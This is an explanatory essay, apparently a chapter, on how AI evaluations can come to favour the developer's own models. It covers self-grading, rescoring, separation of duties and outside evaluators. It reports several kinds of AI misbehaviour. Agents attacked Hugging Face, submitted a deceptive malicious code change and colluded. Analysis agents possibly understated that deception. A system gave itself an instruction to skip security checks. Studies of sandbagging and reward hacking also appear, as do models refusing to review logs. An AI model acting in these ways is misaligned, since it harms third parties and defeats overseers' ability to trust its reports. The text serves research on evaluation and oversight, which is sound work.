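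Even when a person writes the criterion, a model may misread it. All nine participants in the main study wanted a rule against hashtags. One wanted the output to exclude anything taken from a hashtag, while another only wanted the "#" symbol removed. Both got the same code, which looked for the symbol. Further grading didn't help the first participant, because all the candidate checks had the same problem.

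Models can write good rubrics when human grades are used to choose which ones to keep. In the Red Queen experiments, the evolved grader for olympiad proofs wrote its own marking scheme and matched human grades better than ProofAutoGrader, an existing automated grader. Other reference labels can be less reliable than human grades. *Veritas* compares agent-written checks with benchmarks' official verdicts, but some official checks have turned out to be faulty.

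### Changes to developers' own tests

Developers also rewrite tests because they have become too easy. Anthropic did this for the Mythos Preview system card with a test of whether a model notices a false premise in a question.

This kind of rewrite can work against the developer's own models. If the developer of model A in the earlier example replaces the accuracy questions because A scores 90 on them, A may lose some of its lead on that skill. The developer's models are more likely to benefit when staff remove faulty questions but look for them mainly among the ones those models fail.

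None of the evidence described here shows that a developer's tests have come to favour its own models. The warnings that Anthropic and Google DeepMind attach to their scores show that their tests change, but not who benefits. The four experiments each follow one self-improving system, so they can't show whether a changing test favours one company's models over another's.

### Rescoring saved models

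A developer can measure drift by keeping the old version of a test and running the same saved models on both versions. This means freezing the questions, the rubric, the grader and its prompt, and the software that connects them. The results might look like this:

| Model | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's old model | 70 | 75 | +5 |
| Developer's new model | 71 | 78 | +7 |
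| Competitor's model | 74 | 75 | +1 |

Without rescoring, the developer would report 70 for its old model and 78 for its new one, an improvement of eight points. But the new model beats the old one by only one point on the old test and three points on the new test, so most of the improvement comes from the change in the test. The new test also adds five to seven points to the developer's models and only one to the competitor's, which turns the new model's three-point deficit into a three-point lead. A comparison with several unrelated models would be more reliable, because a single competitor might happen to be weak at whatever the new test added.

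If only the rubric or grader has changed, the developer can rescore saved answers without running the models again, as the Red Queen system does. Iacob and colleagues limit the rescoring by changing the grader less and less often. If each change comes after twice as many evaluations as the one before, total rescoring is at most twice the number of original evaluations. New questions take more computation because the models have to answer them. The grader also has to remain available, so one with downloadable weights is safer than one that another company may withdraw.

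Anthropic already scores older models by the new criteria in its behavioural audit. It could also publish the new model's scores under the previous criteria, so that readers could see how much the revision had changed the comparison.

Rescoring can show that two versions of a test give different results, but not which version is better. The old version may have contained faults that unfairly lowered the scores of the developer's models, in which case the new ranking is more accurate. Human reference labels can help settle this.

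The old and new graders might also both report the same false gain, since Zhou's frozen grader accepted more wrong answers as training continued. Luck can have a similar effect. Chen, Zhu and Zheng consider a system that tries 99 useless changes and keeps each one that beats its best score so far on the same test. They calculate that if the errors in the scores are random and independent, the system will keep about four of the changes, and its reported score will rise by about 2.5 times the standard deviation of those errors. A standard deviation of two points would therefore produce an apparent gain of five points. Rescoring answers to the same questions could preserve some of that luck, so the comparison should include questions not used to select the model.

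Correcting a test doesn't correct the systems that learned from it. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which flawed benchmark tasks led a self-improving system to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. A developer that finds a fault in a test used for training therefore needs to examine the resulting models as well as recalculate their scores.

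## Dividing the tasks within one evaluation

Keeping old graders frozen protects one part of an evaluation, and mixing test authors, as Silencer does, protects another. Separation of duties covers the whole evaluation, including the test code and the choice of which runs to discard. Under this approach, the developer decides before testing starts which tasks each model and person may do.

### The precedent in auditing

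Accountants call it a *self-review threat* when auditors judge work that they or their colleagues did earlier. For example, an auditor who designed a client's billing software will tend to trust the figures it produces, and may well miss any mistake in the design again.

Under the US Code (2019), a firm auditing a company with publicly traded securities may not also keep that company's books or design its financial information systems. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, applies a broader standard as well. According to TXCPA's *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022), it considers whether a relationship creates a conflicting interest, has auditors checking their own work, puts them in the role of the client's managers or staff, or makes them the client's advocates. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualifications of accountants*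 (2021) requires auditors to be independent "both in fact and in appearance".

The ban applies even if the auditor has made no mistake, because investors usually couldn't tell if it had. Readers of a system card are in the same position. When Opus 4.6 debugged the software used to test it, the roles were even closer together than the ones US law keeps apart, as if a company's bookkeeper had repaired the auditor's tools.

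The analogy with auditors is weaker on what counts as independence. The rules for auditors are mostly about incentives and relationships, so a firm with no ties to the client qualifies as independent. Two models from different companies may also have no ties, yet have learned the same mistake from the same web pages. Choosing a grader from another company therefore makes it look independent more reliably than it makes it actually independent.

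Models do have one advantage over accounting firms, which is that a developer can test them cheaply. It can give a grader 10,000 answers with known verdicts, measure the bias, change the prompt and try again. But a model can't lose its licence or be sued, so responsibility has to stay with the people who assign the work. (They usually work for the developer, and only an outside organisation can change that.)

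### Who may do which task

The table shows one way to divide the work. "Unrelated" here means that the model comes from another developer and didn't supply any of the target's training data.

| Task | Target model | Related model | Unrelated model | Person | Reason for the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what to measure | No | Suggests | Suggests | Decides | A topic that nobody tests leaves no trace in the results |
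| Write questions or play the user | Extra questions only, scored separately | Yes, alongside other authors | Yes | Yes | A model may do better on its own subjects and phrasing |
| Write the answer key | No | No | Yes, if a program or person checks it | Yes | A mistake shared with the target earns the target a point |
| Write the rubric and grader prompt | No | No | Drafts | Approves | The rubric may describe the family's usual kind of answer |
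| Write or repair test code | No | Drafts | Drafts | Reviews | A model may take its family's failures for bugs |
| Grade answers | No | Only with correction from human labels | Yes | Marks a random sample | Graders may favour themselves and their relatives |
| Discard runs | No | No | Suggests | Decides, by a rule set in advance | A related model may accept the target's excuse |
| Write the report | No | Drafts | Drafts | Approves | A related model may play down a weakness it shares |

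The evidence for these limits is uneven. Experiments have found that self-written answer keys and related graders can distort results by a large amount. Nobody has isolated the effect of having a related model write the rubric or repair the code, so those limits are precautions. The rule for questions is looser because *DevBench* found little family advantage when programs checked the answers, and because Mythos Preview was a much better investigator than its predecessors. If such a model were banned from writing scenarios, the harm from missed problems could outweigh the benefit of reduced bias. A team that can adopt only part of the scheme should probably start with answer keys and grading.

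### Criteria from experts

Having a person decide what to measure doesn't help much if they only approve a model's suggestion. In *Claude’s new auto eval tool*, Husain (2026) describes trying Anthropic's software for building evaluations on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. The tool listed possible failures and recommended one, about when to transfer a call, before Husain and a colleague had read any of the conversations. They accepted it because they thought a typical user would. Later the tool asked them to validate judgements without showing them enough context. This was a single trial of new software, but the approvals would have looked like human oversight in any record. Husain recommends reading the data first, which also gives people a list of failures to compare with the model's.

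Goldfarb and colleagues also divide the work among people. Senior practitioners, such as former intelligence directors and hospital leaders, explain in interviews how they would judge particular AI answers, and a small internal team turns the interviews into written standards. A largely different group of experts then labels answers by those standards, and a senior expert settles disagreements. The team builds an automated grader only after this, then adjusts it until it reproduces the labels.

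If the experts keep disagreeing, the standards can change, but only until the labelling procedure is final. If the grader doesn't match the labels after that, the grader has to change. This prevents the drift Shankar and colleagues observed, where people relaxed a rule because a model kept breaking it. The team also aims to keep 65% of its questions the same from one round to the next and locks that core set before each run.

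The finished grader had an F1 score of 0.86 (1 is perfect) against the experts' consensus on the neutrality of news answers. It also beat general-purpose models on every measure of source quality. That advantage could come from the expert criteria, from fitting the grader to expert labels, or from both, so the comparison is only indirect evidence that experts write better rubrics than models do.

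Someone also has to decide how much each criterion counts. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) requires anyone who combines several scores into one to declare the weights before scoring, justify them and keep a record. In the earlier example of two medical models whose ranking depended on the weights, this would stop a developer from choosing the weights after seeing which model wins.

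### Test code and repeat runs

A program that checks the outcome removes much of the need for a grader. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) recorded 2,160 conversations in which AI agents handled airline and retail customers. In one, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that airline policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, the conversation ends politely, and a model grader passes it.

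Human annotators confirmed 11 such forbidden changes. The grader passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the set-up, and a stronger grader passed 6. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change to the database with whether one had occurred. The rule had an advantage, since the benchmark supplied the expected outcome. But when the stronger grader received the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations the agent had handled correctly. Eleven cases are too few for precise error rates, though they show that a better grader can be a poor substitute for checking what actually happened.

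The code that performs such checks can be faulty too. Im also tested safeguards that were supposed to stop forbidden changes, and they made no significant difference. In the cases Im traced, the safeguards rejected valid requests because the summary they read left out facts such as the order status and whether the customer had proved their identity. A low average score would have shown something was wrong, but finding the cause required tracing individual cases through the software.

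When a model repairs a test, human reviewers can similarly use saved runs to check the repair, which is easier than reading every line of code. Suppose a developer scores 2,000 saved runs with both the old and repaired code, and 40 runs change from failed to passed, 31 of them from the target. A person can read all 40 to see whether the old code had wrongly rejected good solutions. The saved runs should also include some deliberately bad solutions from several models, because a fault in both versions of the code won't show up as a change.

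An independent repeat of part of the evaluation can find other faults, but only if enough of it is independent. Im's grader gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of cases but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring in only 56.2%, so running it again would have confirmed its mistakes. A repeat is more useful if a second team writes its own scoring code from the written specification and applies it to saved answers. The team should also collect some new answers from the target, in case the original software sent it the wrong instructions or tools.

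The sample can be fairly small if the fault is common. If the original code scored 2% of runs wrongly and the second team would notice any such error, the team has a 95% chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 150 runs (1 − 0.98<sup>150</sup>). For a fault that affects one run in a thousand, the chance is only 14%.

### Mixed panels of graders

Grading by several models became popular after Pat Verga and colleagues at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, published *Replacing Judges with Juries* in 2024. Their panel consisted of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, three small models from different companies. In tests of question answering and chat, the panel agreed with people better than GPT-4 did, cost less than a seventh as much and was less biased toward its members' own answers.

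A panel of graders works best when its members make different mistakes. If three graders are each wrong on 10% of answers, independently, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. Suppose instead that all three misgrade the same 6% of answers and that their remaining errors are independent. If each grader is still wrong on 10% overall, the majority is wrong on 6.5%, and adding more graders of the same kind can't bring that below 6%.

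The second case is closer to reality. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would produce a match a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This fits Goel and colleagues' findings and suggests that the panels of 2024 may have been more diverse than a panel of today's best models would be. The five-family committee that still missed many of GPT-5's programming failures had the same weakness.

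Panels are better at removing the quirks of individual graders. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models grade one another on 500 difficult prompts. GLM-4-Flash gave itself a win rate of 34%, while the other graders gave it about 18%. GPT-4o gave itself 26%, while the others gave it 42%. The researchers then trained a small neural network to pull each grader's ratings toward the group's average, using the similarity between each answer and the grader's own as one input. On 100 new prompts with human verdicts, the average correlation between the graders' rankings and the human ranking rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

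The method also made the graders agree with one another much more, but it was trained to do that, so only the comparison with people is evidence of better grading. Zhang and colleagues warn that if most of the graders share a bias, such as favoring long answers, the method may reinforce it. It may also make an unusually good grader slightly worse by making it grade more like the others.

### Hiding the author

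Another way to reduce favouritism is to make it harder for a grader to tell which answer is its own. Removing names is easy. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, went further and altered the answers themselves. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference in pairwise comparisons, but self-preference came back when they removed more of the stylistic differences between the two answers.

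Mahbub and Feng suggest that models recognise and prefer their own answers on many levels of meaning. Wording is one level, and the choice of points and the reasoning behind them could be others. Suppose a grader compares two answers about a burn, written in different styles. Its own answer recommends covering the burn with cling film, and the other recommends a sterile dressing. Changing a few words makes the wording of the grader's own answer less familiar to it. Rewriting both answers in the same plain style leaves the advice as the main difference, and the grader is likely to choose cling film again because it chose it when writing its own answer.

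If this is right, thorough rewriting removes the differences that don't matter and leaves a disagreement in which the grader already favors one side. Part of the first result may have a simpler explanation, which is that clumsy synonyms can make an answer worse, so any grader is less likely to choose it. Either way, developers should remove names and other obvious labels, but they have little reason to put much effort into rewriting answers.

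### Correcting a grader with human labels

People can mark enough answers to estimate a grader's average error and correct for it, even though they can't mark every answer. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a general version for machine-learning models in 2023, called prediction-powered inference.

The model grades a large set of *N* answers. It also grades a smaller random set of *n* answers, which people mark too. A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Then

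corrected average = *F* + (*H* − *G*)

where *F* is the grader's average on the large set, *G* is its average on the small set and *H* is the people's average on the small set. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty due to sampling, is

√( *V*<sub>grader</sub> / *N* + *V*<sub>difference</sub> / *n* )

Here *V*<sub>grader</sub> is the variance of the grader's verdicts, and *V*<sub>difference</sub> is the variance of the difference between the human's and the grader's verdicts on the same answer.

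Suppose a grader passes 79% of 10,000 first-aid answers. On another 400, the verdicts are as follows:

| | Person passes | Person fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 276 | 44 |
| Grader fails | 12 | 68 |

The grader passes 320 of the 400, or 80%, and people pass 288, or 72%. The corrected average is 79% + (72% − 80%) = 71%. Their verdicts differ on 56 answers, so *V*<sub>difference</sub> is 56/400 − 0.08² = 0.1336, and *V*<sub>grader</sub> is 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.1659. The standard error is √(0.1659/10,000 + 0.1336/400) = 0.0187, or 1.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 67% to 75%.

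The 400 human labels alone would have given a standard error of 2.2 points. To get it down to 1.9 points without the grader, people would have had to mark about 575 answers. The 10,000 model grades add only as much precision as about 175 more human labels would, because this grader is wrong so often.

The correction assumes that the small set is a random sample of the same kind of answers, graded by the same version of the grader with the same prompt. The reviews of flagged answers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't qualify, because they leave out everything the grader missed. The answers also have to be independent of one another, or the true uncertainty will be larger than the formula gives.

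Each model also needs its own labels, because a correction estimated from a competitor's answers would remove the grader's general leniency but not its self-preference. With 400 labels for each of two models, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 2.6 points. Detecting a two-point lead reliably would take roughly 3,800 labels per model. At five minutes per answer, that is more than 300 hours of work per model.

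Finally, the human labels have to be right, and random mistakes don't cancel out. If the true pass rate is 72% and people mislabel 10% of both good and bad answers, the pass rate they report will average 67.6%. On some subjects, people disagree far more than that. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected experienced researchers' preferences between AI safety research proposals. The researchers discussed their disagreements, and the final 92 pairs include only preferences they were highly confident in. Even so, Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the labels only 77% of the time.

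Random sampling also works poorly for studying failures as rare as the severe ones in OpenAI's replay of coding tasks. The developer can instead have people read every flagged run and a random sample of the rest, then weight the sampled runs more heavily to account for the unread ones. A serious failure that the grader missed could still go unnoticed, which is one reason to keep the target from grading its own safety test even when people correct the average.

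### Accuracy or independence

The main objection to separating duties is that the most accurate grader is often related to the model being evaluated. A developer's newest model may grade better than any unrelated model available to the developer, so excluding it could make the evaluation worse.

Anthropic has given conflicting advice on whether a model should grade itself. Its guide for developers recommends avoiding human grading where possible and calls Claude "highly capable of grading itself". But Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers who study how AI affects users, lists a model that grades "itself or its relatives" among common flaws. By that standard, Anthropic's own behavioural audit has this flaw, because it uses Claude models to grade Claude models. *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* recommends checking graders against expert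 labels and reporting the agreement, considering a different model as grader, and reading a sample of transcripts by hand. It also suggests publishing enough material for others to reproduce the results.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* extended the company's advice to designing, running and reporting safety tests in general. It points out that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that it "scored better on a set of evals someone built". The safety claim therefore depends partly on who builds and grades those tests.

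Saving compute can be another reason to use a related grader. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude judge the safety of each conversation immediately after responding. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. Because self-grading supplements other monitoring here, it can be useful even if it is biased. Bias is a bigger problem in an evaluation that produces a published score. Agreement with another classifier also doesn't show how much harm both of them miss.

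A grader can be more accurate than another grader and still rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose 70% of the target's answers are good, compared with 72% of a competitor's. A strong grader related to the target passes 98% of good answers, 5% of the competitor's bad answers and 15% of the target's bad answers. A weaker, unrelated grader passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones from either model. The related grader passes 73.1% of the target's answers and 72.0% of the competitor's, so it wrongly ranks the target first. The unrelated grader passes 72.0% and 73.2%, so it ranks them correctly.

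| | Target | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Truly good answers | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Passed by the strong related grader | 73.1% | 72.0% |
| Passed by the weak unrelated grader | 72.0% | 73.2% |

The strong grader correctly grades about 94% of the target's answers and 97% of the competitor's, but it ranks the wrong model first. The weak grader correctly grades only about 84% of answers, yet it ranks the models in the right order. It also shrinks the gap between them from 2 points to 1.2, so the developer would need about 10,600 answers per model to detect it, compared with about 4,000 with perfect grading.

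The weak grader succeeds here only because it is equally lenient toward both models. Real weak graders may miss subtle mistakes and so favour whichever model makes them. The weak grader is also worse at finding dangerous answers, since it overlooks 30% of the bad ones. To find them, a developer can use both graders and have a person read any answer that either one flags. A related grader's bias matters less in this arrangement, because a person still reads an answer it wrongly passes if the other grader flags it.

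The objection to excluding the strong grader is more persuasive when there are enough human labels to correct for the grader's average bias. The precision of the corrected average then depends on how much the grader's errors vary from answer to answer. Suppose a related grader wrongly passes 5% of all answers and makes no other mistakes. With 400 human labels and 10,000 model grades, the corrected average has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. An unrelated grader that wrongly passes 10% of all answers and wrongly fails another 10% has no average bias, but its standard error is about 2.3 points, slightly worse than using the 400 human labels alone. A developer with such labels should therefore prefer the accurate related grader, while one without them has more reason to choose an unrelated grader.

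The hardest cases are subjects where few people can mark the answers and there is no reference solution or program for checking them. The developer can then publish scores from both a strong related grader and the best unrelated one. The difference between the scores gives readers a rough idea of how much the choice of grader matters, but it doesn't show mistakes that both graders make.

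## Outside evaluators and the models they rely on

An outside organisation doesn't sell the model it tests, which removes one conflict of interest. But it often has more transcripts than its staff can read, so it uses models to read them. If those models come from the developer under evaluation, a related model is judging the target again. METR reports on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens (the units of text companies use to charge for their models), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

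### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of hacking skill attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour on its premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, gives an unusually frank account of depending on the developer's model to do this kind of research.

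The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Even if each transcript were only one million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators therefore left most of the reading to AI agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and often directed large groups of sub-agents. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of the model, worth about $400,000.

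GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an unreleased OpenAI research model had powered nearly all the others. As the analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore examining its own behavior in a small part of the evidence, and probably a related model's behavior in the rest. OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used the research model, so readers can't tell how closely the two models are related.

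The investigation also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Safety filters interfered with the analysis until OpenAI provided access without them. OpenAI also raised the team's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR describes OpenAI as forthcoming throughout, but a less willing company could have slowed the work by leaving the limit unchanged.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's own investigation was adequate. Using an unrelated model for the analysis would not have changed the agreed questions.

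### Errors in the analysis

Some of the analysis agents' mistakes could have come from any model. One agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared a draft figure, and the team did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts.

More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent failed to make clear that this was deceptive. The team had another analysis agent, using the same model, review the case. It wrongly suggested that the first had *overstated* the problem, partly because the other agents in the group had approved the change. METR has no specific evidence that either analysis agent understated the deception on purpose.

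This apparent family preference may instead be uncritical reading, since a model that summarises a long first-person account may take the narrator's side whoever the narrator is. To test this, researchers could have GPT-5.6 Sol and a Claude model each summarise misbehaviour by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, then have people check whether the summaries leave out deception. If, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out of 30% of its summaries for OpenAI's agents and 28% for Anthropic's, uncritical reading would explain most of the omissions. The errors also don't all favour OpenAI. The investigators worry that the summaries were too charitable about deception, but also that they may have exaggerated how capable and well coordinated the agents were.

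The team couldn't rule out deliberate deception either. During the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and reading the transcripts might have made collusion more salient to it. The team didn't notice any lies, but isn't confident that it would have.

### How METR checked the work

The investigators spot-checked what they could. This was hard because excerpts made little sense without context and the agents had written well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators had to defer to the agents "to a substantial extent".

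The team checked its data more systematically. To find out whether transcripts were missing, it drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the action that had produced it. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message activity. It had to reconstruct when individual actions happened, and it validated the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. The team also merged two message categories in its figure because the model that sorted messages by type was especially unreliable at separating them. These checks support the report's counts and timeline more than its descriptions of what the agents were thinking, where a sympathetic summary could do the most harm.

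METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. It also considers a similar investigation without AI "completely infeasible" in the time available. Both claims are plausible, but neither addresses the option of using another developer's model as a check. OpenAI allowed the team to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so it would probably have refused to send full transcripts to a competitor. A model with downloadable weights could have run on OpenAI's own computers, though. It might have been a weaker analyst, but it would only have needed to reread the transcripts behind the report's main anecdotes.

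### A test of AI auditors

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) examined the question that METR's investigation raised. It used MALT, a set of agent logs that METR collected and human reviewers labelled for misbehaviour. Five models searched the logs for the same misbehaviour: GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

With 5% of innocent logs wrongly flagged, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a better score) and about 80% of the sandbagging (a model deliberately doing worse than it can). Researchers staged most of the sandbagging, typically by instructing a model to fail and then editing the instruction out of its written reasoning, so the results may not carry over to a model that hides its ability unprompted.

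Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet good enough where it is important to catch nearly every case. Suppose 100 of 10,000 logs contain sandbagging. At the rates above, an auditor flags 80 of those and 495 of the 9,900 innocent logs. Only 14% of its 575 flags are right, and it misses 20 cases. But anyone who knows its error rates can still work out how common sandbagging is:

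(share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 1%

The estimate will be wrong if the auditor's error rates differ between models. If it catches only 60% of the cases involving its own family, it flags 555 logs, and the formula gives 0.73%. A small change in the false-alarm rate has an even larger effect. If that rate is instead 6% for these logs, the auditor flags 674 of them, and the estimate rises to 2.3%. Evaluators therefore need to measure both error rates separately for each model they investigate, just as they need separate human labels to correct a grader's scores.

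Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether models judge other models from the same company more leniently. They also found that two newer Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the logs. They didn't try to get around the refusals, because they wanted to keep METR's original prompt for comparison. An evaluator may end up using a model related to the one being tested because only its developer will switch off the filters.

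The 80% figure doesn't show how well METR's analysis agents did, because their task was different. Hall and Thompson asked for a verdict on misbehaviour in agent logs, while METR's agents had to decide which events mattered across more than a thousand connected transcripts and explain them.

### What AEF-1 requires

The main attempt to define an independent evaluator is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations. Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum, and its *Governance* page dates the standard to December 2025. AEF-1 ends with a checklist.

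Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". This doesn't rule out payment. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped develop the standard, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it discloses in every public report whether it received funding.

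The checklist includes an item on whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose other potential conflicts, including equity stakes.

SecureBio's own practices show how an evaluator can meet the standard's terms on access and publication. It asks for a version of the model close to the one customers will use, and another without safety filters. It says publicly when its access was too limited to judge something relevant. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the write-up. The developer sees the report in advance and can point out confidential business information, but cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio tells readers whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

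### Bak-Coleman's objections

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the Forum's members are independent only on paper. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities, and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether people would trust an environmental watchdog with similar ties to BP and Shell.

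The post documents these ties but does not show that they changed any finding. Ties alone are enough to create a conflict of interest, but its seriousness depends on how directly the money is connected to the evaluation. A charity whose donor holds shares in a developer has less influence over an evaluator than the developer would.

People involved in the Forum replied by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) responded with a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, which checks the standard for gaps.

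The clearest gap in AEF-1 is that its employment question covers only concurrent work for the developer, so it misses someone who left last month or has a job offer pending. The journal *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months. According to Bak-Coleman, one person on a recent METR assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and the checklist answer was still "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures, so METR did not hide the talks. The checklist question is too narrow, and adding a look-back period and a line about job offers would fix it.

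Section 2.2 also doesn't bar a competitor of the assessed company from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in the interpretability company Goodfire in 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its assessors. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't prevent the assessment. Bak-Coleman also objects that evaluators' donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

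The hardest problem to fix is evaluators' dependence on future access. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may not be invited back, and this pressure exists even if no one on its team owns shares in the company or wants a job there. No checklist can remove it. In its report on the OpenAI incident, METR acknowledges that its investigators knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

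### Access and independence

*Embedded evaluators* work inside a company with access similar to its staff's. The heads of several leading developers called for them in September 2026. The case for them is strong when models help design their own evaluations, because most of the steps where a model can influence its own test don't appear in the finished system card. An embedded evaluator could check which evaluation code Claude Opus 4.6 had repaired, who had approved the changes, and which runs staff had discarded.

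AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out what it would take for such evaluations to be credible. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed it, as did the heads of several organisations that could be hired under it. It has five conditions:

1. Companies should use evaluators that they don't own or govern and that have no other significant business with them. No reward may depend on the findings, and the evaluator keeps full editorial control.
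2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the company's board, and redactions should be narrow and come from a process with a time limit.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and funding should continue even after such conclusions.
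5. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The fourth condition comes closest to answering Bak-Coleman's point about future access. It protects an evaluator's funding and shields it from lawsuits, but doesn't oblige the company to invite the evaluator back.

Companies have started to act on these ideas. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding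 may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

Greater access also has a drawback, which became visible when METR assessed how much Anthropic's research was speeding up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

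METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents these conclusions without much of their support. Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it could help competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know evidence is missing but can't judge whether it supports the conclusions.

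When an evaluator sees more inside a company, more of its evidence is likely to be confidential, so readers have to rely more on its judgement. Embedding therefore makes gaps in the rules on independence more serious. It also makes the evaluator's choice of models matter more, because nobody outside can repeat the analysis with a different one. Anthropic gave METR free tokens for this assessment too, and according to Bot Mutiny, METR used most of them for data analysis. Claude models therefore presumably helped analyse Anthropic's own progress. The risk is smaller than in the OpenAI investigation because much of the data was numerical, such as benchmark scores and headcount, and people can recompute a number more easily than they can recheck a summary.

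Embedding evaluators at the developer may increase their reliance on its models. The Forum's fifth condition includes access to the same tools as the company's staff, and those tools include its AI models. When confidential data can't leave the developer's premises, the developer's model is the most convenient one to use. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that can't finish its analysis without the company's model arguably depends on it operationally.

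One alternative is an investigator with legal powers. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticises OpenAI's terms and asks for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The commenter suggests that if companies refuse, the law should require this access for severe incidents. A public investigator with that power wouldn't have to worry about future invitations, but would also need a model to read the same mass of transcripts.

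### Rules about the evaluator's models

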